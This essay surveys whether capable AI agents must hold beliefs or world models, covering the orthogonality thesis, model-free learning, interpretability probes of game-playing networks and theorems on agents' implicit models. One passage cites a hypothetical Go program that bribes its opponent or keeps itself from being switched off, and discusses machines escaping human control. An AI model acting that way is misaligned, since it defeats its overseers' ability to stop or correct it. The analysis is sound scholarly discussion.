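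This formula does not refer to beliefs, and natural selection shows that the omission matters, because it is a real process that solves very hard design problems without beliefs. It eventually produced rabbits and butterflies by keeping the chance mutations that helped creatures reproduce, without predicting anything or having a picture of a rabbit in advance. Bostrom did not mention natural selection in this passage, but it supports his suggestion better than anything he wrote there.

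However, Yudkowsky called natural selection stupid by human standards because it took billions of years. He distinguished the power to shape the world from intelligence, which he defined as the efficient use of time, memory and other resources to shape it. A reader commented under his post that without this distinction, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility. In another comment, Shane Legg wrote that a target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target is easy to find if every step toward it brings a visible improvement, while a larger one can be practically impossible to find if the clues are misleading. Natural selection therefore shows that optimization can happen without beliefs, but not that a system without beliefs can efficiently solve many kinds of problem.

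The term is also less neutral about desire than about belief, because the formula needs an order of preference to say which outcomes are "at least as good". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky allowed this order to be implicit. He thought it useful to treat something as an optimizer when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its internal details. For example, an opponent of Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than the final position of the pieces. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that the observer need not mention beliefs. A system can therefore count as pursuing a goal without any inner state that works like a desire.

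### Whether prediction already requires belief

Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. These activities seem to involve beliefs and desires, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition is based only on results. Danaher argued in 2012 that means-ends reasoning must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. A machine that predicts rain seems to expect rain, and expecting something is very close to believing it. Means-ends reasoning also starts from an end, which looks like a desire. If these objections are right, Bostrom's definition rules out the machine that the No-Belief Defence describes, and the defence works only by using "intelligence" in a different sense from the rest of the paper.

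Bostrom could avoid this charge by judging intelligence only by results. Block's lookup table, or the table that copies AIXI, would then count as the alien system, and programmers could in principle write a different table for each goal. But these tables show only that such a system is logically possible, while Bostrom required that someone could build it. The tables also make no predictions while they run, so it is doubtful that they are intelligent by his own definition.

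A better reply is that a machine can make predictions without storing separate propositions. In their 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The network stored its answers in the strengths of its connections, and every connection could affect many answers, so no part of the network held just one. They also trained another network on the same statements plus one more, and its connection strengths differed throughout from those of the first. A much larger network might predict the results of actions in the same way, without any part that stands for a single claim.

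This reply is a strong objection to the view that intelligence requires a structured belief system, because it describes a way of storing information that nobody can update one belief at a time. It is a weaker objection to the view that intelligence requires beliefs of some kind. The network still contains the information that dogs have fur and uses it to answer, so a critic can say that it has beliefs, even though they are not stored separately. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore more plausible as a claim that a superintelligence might lack separate beliefs than as a claim that it might have nothing like beliefs.

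A machine that can handle many kinds of problem needs information about much more than one narrow task. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagined a greatly improved program for the board game Go. An ordinary Go program has information only about the board. The improved program might find that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Even without beliefs, a machine that acted on such possibilities would need inner states that differed depending on whether its opponent was honest or corrupt. These states need not be separate sentences, but if the machine can combine them freely, for instance to work out that a corrupt opponent might accept money to leave the power on, the states begin to look like separate beliefs.

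Müller and Cannon made a different charge of equivocation against the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They accepted the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, which finds good means to a fixed goal. But they argued that a machine could escape human control only if it had "general" intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compared a foot soldier, who carries out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They argued that a machine with general intelligence should also be able to reconsider its final goal.

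Müller and Cannon's argument is a problem for anyone who combines the two kinds of intelligence without saying so. However, a general who gives up a battle to win the war is still pursuing a goal he already had. A machine could also revise many of its plans for the sake of paperclips and never find a reason to stop wanting paperclips. Müller and Cannon would answer that people sometimes revise even their deepest goals on ethical grounds. That shows only that some intelligent agents do this, not that every possible one must.

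### Incoherent beliefs

Bostrom had a better argument for doubting that a superintelligence needs perfectly coherent beliefs. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. The agent will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets at that price, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a "Dutch book".

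Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little from such incoherence if it does not expect to meet clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. Leaving some beliefs incoherent may even help, because checking them all takes effort. He added that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. The point about bookmakers has limits, since many ordinary decisions resemble bets. A farmer who overestimates the chances of both drought and flood will spend too much on preparing for each. A very intelligent agent would therefore probably be fairly coherent where mistakes have serious consequences, but not everywhere.

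### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defended orthogonality at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but did not use the idea of a machine without beliefs. He first conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. For instance, an agent that wants to be much less efficient is unlikely to become or remain highly intelligent. A goal may also be so complicated that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He therefore defended only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

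His simplest example was AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, which pursues whatever reward signal someone connects to it. If the signal rewards paperclips, AIXI will find the best way to get that reward, with no other change to its design. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* notes a limit to this flexibility in AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could run, which can care only about what its senses receive. It can pursue a signal that reports diamonds, but it would be hard to redesign it to care about the diamonds themselves.

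Since nobody can build AIXI, Armstrong imagined an agent with similarly unlimited resources whose task is to design a practical machine with the same goal. If the designer can succeed, the practical machine can exist, even though the designer cannot. Anyone who rejects the thesis for some goal must claim that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. The argument does not prove that the designer would succeed, because even unlimited intelligence cannot design a machine that is impossible.

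Armstrong also considered an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A less intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could ask the oracle what would happen if it took different actions, such as buying a steel mill or borrowing money first, and then take the action that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would form a superintelligent paperclip maker. Someone could replace paperclips with another goal without changing the oracle.

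*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out a gap in Armstrong's case. He spent much of it arguing against the view that all superintelligences designed by people would end up with one of a few goals. The orthogonality thesis would also fail if large classes of goals were out of reach, and Armstrong admitted that his argument was weaker against this possibility. He also deliberately left aside the debate about whether moral facts exist, so he did not directly answer the motivating-belief objection. But if an oracle can be combined with a paperclip maker, a system can answer questions about the world accurately without having moral goals.

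Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, objected to the use of AIXI on other grounds. He regarded the reference machine, on which AIXI's performance depends, as a kind of body. Every body favours some goals over others, so he concluded that intelligence and goals are not independent. This is a good objection to the idea that a designer can attach any goal to a given machine without any drawback. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some suitable machine exists for each goal, because the designer may choose a different body for each one.

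### Orthogonality without the No-Belief Defence

Armstrong's examples contain clear analogues of beliefs and desires. AIXI has credences about its environment and a reward to pursue, and the oracle's answers are separate statements about what would happen. Yudkowsky argued in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would use their ordinary beliefs about steel and factories. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if every intelligent machine must have beliefs.

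A machine without separate beliefs might make the orthogonality thesis harder to defend. On the small grid, the planner needs only one mark moved to pursue a new goal, whereas the other agent needs a new table. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar argument against orthogonality. If an agent's beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, some of its values will change as its understanding improves. But Arbital notes that the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent exists for each combination of intelligence and goal, so a different table for each goal would be enough.

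The orthogonality thesis could also be false even if machines without beliefs are possible. Perhaps someone could build such machines at every level of intelligence, but only with a few particular goals. They would then show that high intelligence does not require beliefs, but they would not help Bostrom defend orthogonality.

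## 2013–2025: programs that learn without being given a model

By the end of 2013, a program had learned to play several video games using only the screen and the score, without being given a model of the games. As such programs improved, researchers began to ask what a neural network contains once it has learned to do a task well.

### Learning the values of moves

A model-free learner can solve the small grid by keeping a number for each move in each cell, which estimates how much reward will follow. All the numbers start at 0. After every move, the learner corrects one of them by a rule called Q-learning:

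new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next cell − old value)

Here α (alpha) sets the size of the correction and γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 1, for reaching the goal in D1. The first time the learner moves down from D2 into the goal, the value of that move becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. The next time it moves right from C2 to D2, the best move in D2 is worth 0.5, so the value of "right" in C2 becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Over many runs the values spread back to the start, and the learner can then follow the highest-valued move in each cell, although the values contain no record that "right" in C2 leads to D2.

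A video game has far too many possible screens for such a table. In work published in 2013 and 2015, researchers at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the values from the pixels. A single design learned 49 Atari games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score in over half of them. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points. The results showed that a program can play many games well without being given a model, but not whether the network had formed one of its own.

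### Planning with a given or a learned model

Other programs of the period did plan, which in this field means using a model of the environment to choose or improve actions. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, so it could compute the exact position each move leads to. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its network estimates which moves are promising and how likely it is to win, and a search uses both estimates to choose which continuations to examine.

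MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches in a similar way but has to learn its model from experience. The model predicts only the rewards, chances of winning and likely good moves that the search uses, and does not need to predict what the board will look like. So even an explicit world model may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a picture of the world.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could play strong chess without searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, analyzed every legal move in each position for 0.05 seconds and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor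 8,864 days.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version has 270 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues thought the gap might arise because people resign lost games that programs would play on, because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs and tested each on 10,000 chess puzzles. Leela Chess Zero, in the table, is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles.

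| Program | Searches? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions appeared in the training data. The network also learned from more than 50 estimates per weight. It is therefore very different from Block's table, although in both cases much of the work took place before the machine ran.

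The program fails partly because it receives only the current position. It cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When several moves all seem certain to win, it may switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and occasionally it draws or loses as a result. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check the five best moves and pick one whenever all five scored above 99 per cent, so the program's results on Lichess depend slightly on search.

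The word "searchless" describes the program around the network, but the network itself may still do something like a search. Among smaller networks of equal size, those with two layers solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles and those with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that deeper networks might carry out more steps of a repeated calculation. Depth may help for other reasons too, so the result only hints at search within the network.

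More recent networks also play well in a single pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a version of Leela's network that plays at grandmaster level without search. At least in chess, a machine can play very well without explicit planning, but planning improves its play, and the strongest programs still search.

### A board inside an Othello network

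*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied an Othello network that, unlike Ruoss and colleagues' network, was not given the board. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5", as if they were words in a sentence. It had no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours.

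After training on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT ranked an illegal next move first only 0.01 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised sequences.

Li and colleagues used probes to find out what the network had learned. As a network processes its input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some feature from these activations alone, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

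That probe was nonlinear, so it could do more than compute a weighted sum of the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. The comparison with random weights makes this less likely but does not exclude it. Simpler, linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work if they look for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The network therefore did have a simple code for the board.

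A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the new predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second test is more impressive because those boards cannot have appeared in the training data, so the network must have combined information about separate squares.

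Later work supports the main finding but limits how far it extends. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models learned the layout of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the original network's probes with what someone could predict from the list of moves without working out which discs changed colour. The evidence for a world model remains strongest when the probes look for "mine" and "yours". But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested other models trained on game moves and found only a weak causal link between the board a probe reads and the moves the model predicts. Researchers who can read a board from a network therefore still have to check whether the network uses it.

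### Plans inside a Sokoban player

A planner needs information about the future as well as the current board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

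The program learned from rewards over 250 million steps, using a design that has no explicit world model. It performs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and its memory has the same layout as the Sokoban grid. According to Bush and colleagues, agents of this design do better at the game than MuZero.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the program does later, so the current picture does not contain them directly. Probes that read the program's memory did far better than probes that read only the puzzle.

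Together, the answers for all the squares trace a route. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and saw the program replace some that turned out to be blocked. When they made the program wait for five steps before moving, the routes in its memory became better predictions of what it would do.

They then designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the program's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as part of the player's path. With changes to the third layer, the program took the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. When the two routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent, and changes to the first layer succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time.

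This is strong evidence that the program forms routes and follows them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues also used a looser definition of planning than usual, which requires a program to predict the consequences of its actions but not to have an explicit world model. Someone who keeps the stricter definition could accept all the results and still deny that the program plans.

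The program's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that search for food and avoid predators. All these agents learned without an explicit model, but "model-free" poorly describes what at least one of them contains. Nobody designed or asked for the Sokoban program's routes, whereas Brooks had wired his robots' layers by hand.

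### Orbits without a law of force

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The paper begins with Johannes Kepler, who could predict where a planet would be because its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force, F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

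Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it a little further to predict the strength of the force, and used another program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

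Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves. This fits with Li and colleagues' results, since a probe can find most of the board even when a network relies mainly on the parts that affect legal moves.

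Two papers from February 2026 dispute what the orbit result means. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra training damaged what it was supposed to measure. In their version of the experiment, the training made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. Three of Vafa and colleagues' five formulas do contain only a mass. A linear probe of the unchanged network gave readings that had a correlation above 0.90 with Newton's inverse-square rule. After the extra training, the correlation fell to about 0.05.

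This is a serious objection to the test, but being able to read the force from a network does not show that the network has learned a law of force. If a planet's last two positions along a line are 10 and 12 and the network predicts 13, subtracting the last move, 2, from the predicted move, 1, gives the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that predicts orbits accurately will therefore tend to contain the force in some form, whether or not it can use the force for anything else.

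Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and explain why. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated words, so it had to learn which bins were close together and did so only roughly. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

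Two networks can therefore predict the same orbits using different models, and a third can predict them without a clear model that researchers agree on. High performance on a fixed task shows that a network has the information the task requires, but not that the information is in a form that carries over to other tasks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are practically identical. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each generated by a small network that receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced variations on them. Over many generations, they bred a picture of a skull.

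Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. They then drew the output of every unit in both networks as an image. In the bred network, the skull's left–right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight opens or closes the mouth. In the second network, the symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing any weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

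They called the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape of both sides of the face, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesized that ordinary training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models. For example, a model might count bricks and apples in different ways, so learning a better way to count bricks would not help it count apples.

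If the hypothesis is right, a network could give excellent answers and still lack separate beliefs. Soru raises a similar worry about language models, and Ramsey and colleagues described similar networks in 1990.

The evidence for large models is limited. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledged that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argued that the fractures might remain unseen. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Picbreeder's networks also differ from the trained ones in more than one way, since their structure grew over time and people chose which ones survived.

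Follow-up experiments have begun to separate these causes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions instead of fractured ones, but only if the network has a suitable depth and pattern of connections.

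The fractured network is just as good if it only ever has to draw one skull, but how a network is organised may matter most when it has to keep learning. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), better-organised networks are less likely to lose old abilities as they learn new ones.

### When a readable state becomes a belief

A board that a probe can read from the network is a belief in the representational sense only if the network also uses it in reasoning, since a probe could read a board from a photograph too. Li and colleagues' interventions provide evidence that the network does use it, because changing one square changed the predicted moves in the right way. The state of a square is therefore at least comparable to the planner's mark for "wall in C1".

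A person who believes a disc is white can use that belief at once to count the white discs, explain a move or answer a question. Vafa and colleagues tested something similar by training their Othello transformer further to judge which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network of the same design with no earlier training on Othello. The earlier training helped, but the network could answer the new question only after the researchers had changed its weights.

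The Othello board does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements of accuracy and, in the original network, use. Its squares can also change one at a time, which is part of what makes beliefs a system. But the network has only one subject, so nobody can test whether it represents different subjects in the same form. The routes in the Sokoban program also guide its actions and can change separately, but they concern only what the program will do in one kind of puzzle.

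These studies make it harder to cite model-free learning as evidence that capable machines can do without inner models, because training often produced partial models without being designed to, though the studies do not show that it must. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, but that acting effectively often requires capturing relevant parts of the world implicitly. Showing whether this is always required of agents that pursue many different goals takes a proof, and a theorem published in 2025 answers the question under certain assumptions.

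## 2025–2026: theorems on what a capable agent must know

Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind answered Brooks with a proof in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, an observer can calculate from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The proof does not depend on how the agent learned or what goes on inside it, so it covers model-free learners as well as planners.

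### The assumptions

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the next state follows with a fixed probability, P. The agent always sees which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

The small grid meets these conditions. Suppose the floor in B1 is slippery, so that "up" leads to B2 only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B1. A good world model of the grid should contain that probability, 0.3.

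A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, which is a goal of depth 3 because it has three subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

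Even the best possible agent sometimes fails in an uncertain world, so the theorem's failure rate is relative to that agent's performance. A failure rate of δ (delta) means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60 per cent of the time.

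### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose we give the agent on the grid a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move right first and then succeed with "up" in B1 at most three times in ten attempts, or move up first and then succeed more than three times. The first move only shows which alternative the agent has chosen. The agent then walks to B1 and tries "up" ten times, returning between attempts. It can always get back to B1 and has no deadline, so its chances depend only on the slippery floor.

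We then repeat the question with other limits in place of three:

| Limit | Chance of at most this many successes | Chance of more | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most |

The best possible agent switches from "more" to "at most" when the limit reaches 3. Someone who knows nothing about the floor can see this switch in the agent's first moves and estimate the probability as 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. This is much like measuring a person's credence from their bets. A person's bets may reflect a mistaken opinion, but this agent has to bet well to meet the required success rate, so its switching point must lie near the real probability.

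A less capable agent reveals less. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one, so ten attempts need a goal of depth 21. The general result is:

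error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth n = 101, which allow 50 attempts, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.1 if δ = 0.5. The error is also at most about 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), if it keeps up that rate for goals of depth 1,001.

Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 can be as large as 0.014, more than the probability itself, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. It needs to know about such accidents only if it pursues longer goals, which give them more chances to happen.

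The theorem assumes the agent succeeds at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n either-or goals for each probability. An agent that has mastered this small set has enough information, in principle, to work out how to pursue any other goal in the same environment.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no limit on the error when n is 1, because it then divides by zero. A different formula would not help, because Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only has goals that it must reach at the next step, its policy puts no limit on any of the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

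Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A doctor can choose the better of two drugs without knowing how often either one cures people. If every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, and those effects can't be inferred from the agent's choice.

This explains what was wrong with the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby concluded that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues pointed out that a controller can satisfy the theorem by doing the same thing in every state, though such a controller is hardly a model of anything. A machine therefore needs information about probabilities only when it has to coordinate several steps.

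### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
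|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so strictly speaking the theorem did not apply to any of them. The estimates were still good when the agents did well on average, which suggests that the result does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that an agent is competent at every goal.

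The agents in this test were planners that each built an explicit model from training data and used it to choose actions. The procedure recovered the model from those choices alone. The remaining error at great depth is probably the error in the agents' own models. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure works, but it is no evidence that a model-free learner would acquire a model, because these agents had models from the start.

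### What it means to contain a model

The theorem concerns the agent's policy, and a table can have the same policy as a planner. If programmers wrote out the right action for every goal and situation on the grid, the table would switch at the same limit as the planner, and an observer could recover the same 0.3 from it. The table contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although no part of it represents the slippery floor and it never calculates with 0.3.

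Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They made no claim about what the agent knows. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents is therefore right about the information a policy must contain, but it does not settle whether a general agent must have beliefs in the representational sense, because such beliefs must also take part in reasoning.

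The size of the table is another reason to expect such beliefs. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so each extra level multiplies how many digits that number has. A real machine would have to compress the table. An obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and calculate with them, as a planner does, though nobody has proved that it is the only way.

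### Random choices and simpler questions

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Random choices also make the switching point harder to locate, which raises the limit on the error. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the limit rises from 0.07 to 0.11 if δ = 0, and from 0.09 to 0.18 if δ = 0.4.

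Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that do not choose at random. The original goals allow successes and failures in any order, so they combine a huge number of alternative sequences. His simpler goals combine only two, such as one success or a run of failures. On the slippery floor, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row have 0.34, and four have 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. So an agent's choices can reveal a good deal about its environment even if the agent is not very general.

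### Agents that cannot see everything

Most real agents do not see the full state of the world. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds for them, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the either-or goals require little skill. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts and can reach a goal without noticing, so it only has to know at the outset which alternative is more likely.

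The result requires goals defined over the real states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same to it, a perfect agent does not need the real probabilities. Cifuentes pointed this out and left open which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases. Goals about observations are closer to what developers can train an agent on, so his positive result is weaker than it first appears.

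Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asked what an agent's memory must distinguish. Suppose a robot sees someone put a key in the left or the right drawer, each equally often, and later has to bet on where it is. Before the bet, someone moves the key to the other drawer 10 per cent of the time. The best strategy wins 90 per cent of the bets. If the robot's memory is in the same state whichever drawer it saw the key go into, it can win only half of them, which is about 44 per cent fewer than the best strategy (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9). Any robot that does better must have a memory that depends on what it saw.

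This is closer to a proof that capable agents have beliefs, because the difference must exist inside the robot and affect its bet. Nayebi also required agents to do well only on average, not at every test, and allowed them to choose at random. But a memory can differ between the two cases without having a separate part that stands for the key. One of his corollaries is that when the tests fall into separate blocks, good performance favours what he calls informational modularity. That points toward structure, though a module for a whole block of tests is much coarser than a single belief.

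Nayebi also proved that an agent can pass all the tests without information about what would have happened otherwise. If 60 per cent of patients recover on a drug and 50 per cent on a placebo, we cannot tell from these figures whether a particular patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered anyway. People have many beliefs of this kind, and none of these theorems shows that a capable machine needs them.

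In all the theorems about either-or goals, the agent is told its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their goal and observe only their own history, so whatever they need to know about their situation must be in their memory.

### Models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubted that any realistic agent does well at every goal. They proved that an imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on its goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate below 1 at some goal, provided that goals can be deep enough.

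They therefore tested one transition at a time. An agent that buys things online may depend heavily on a few steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and can be wrong about the rest of the website. For goals that isolate a single transition, they proved that the error is at most:

1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.005 for an agent that handles these goals perfectly and 0.037 for one with δ = 0.1. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent is right about a transition but cannot discover an unknown probability.

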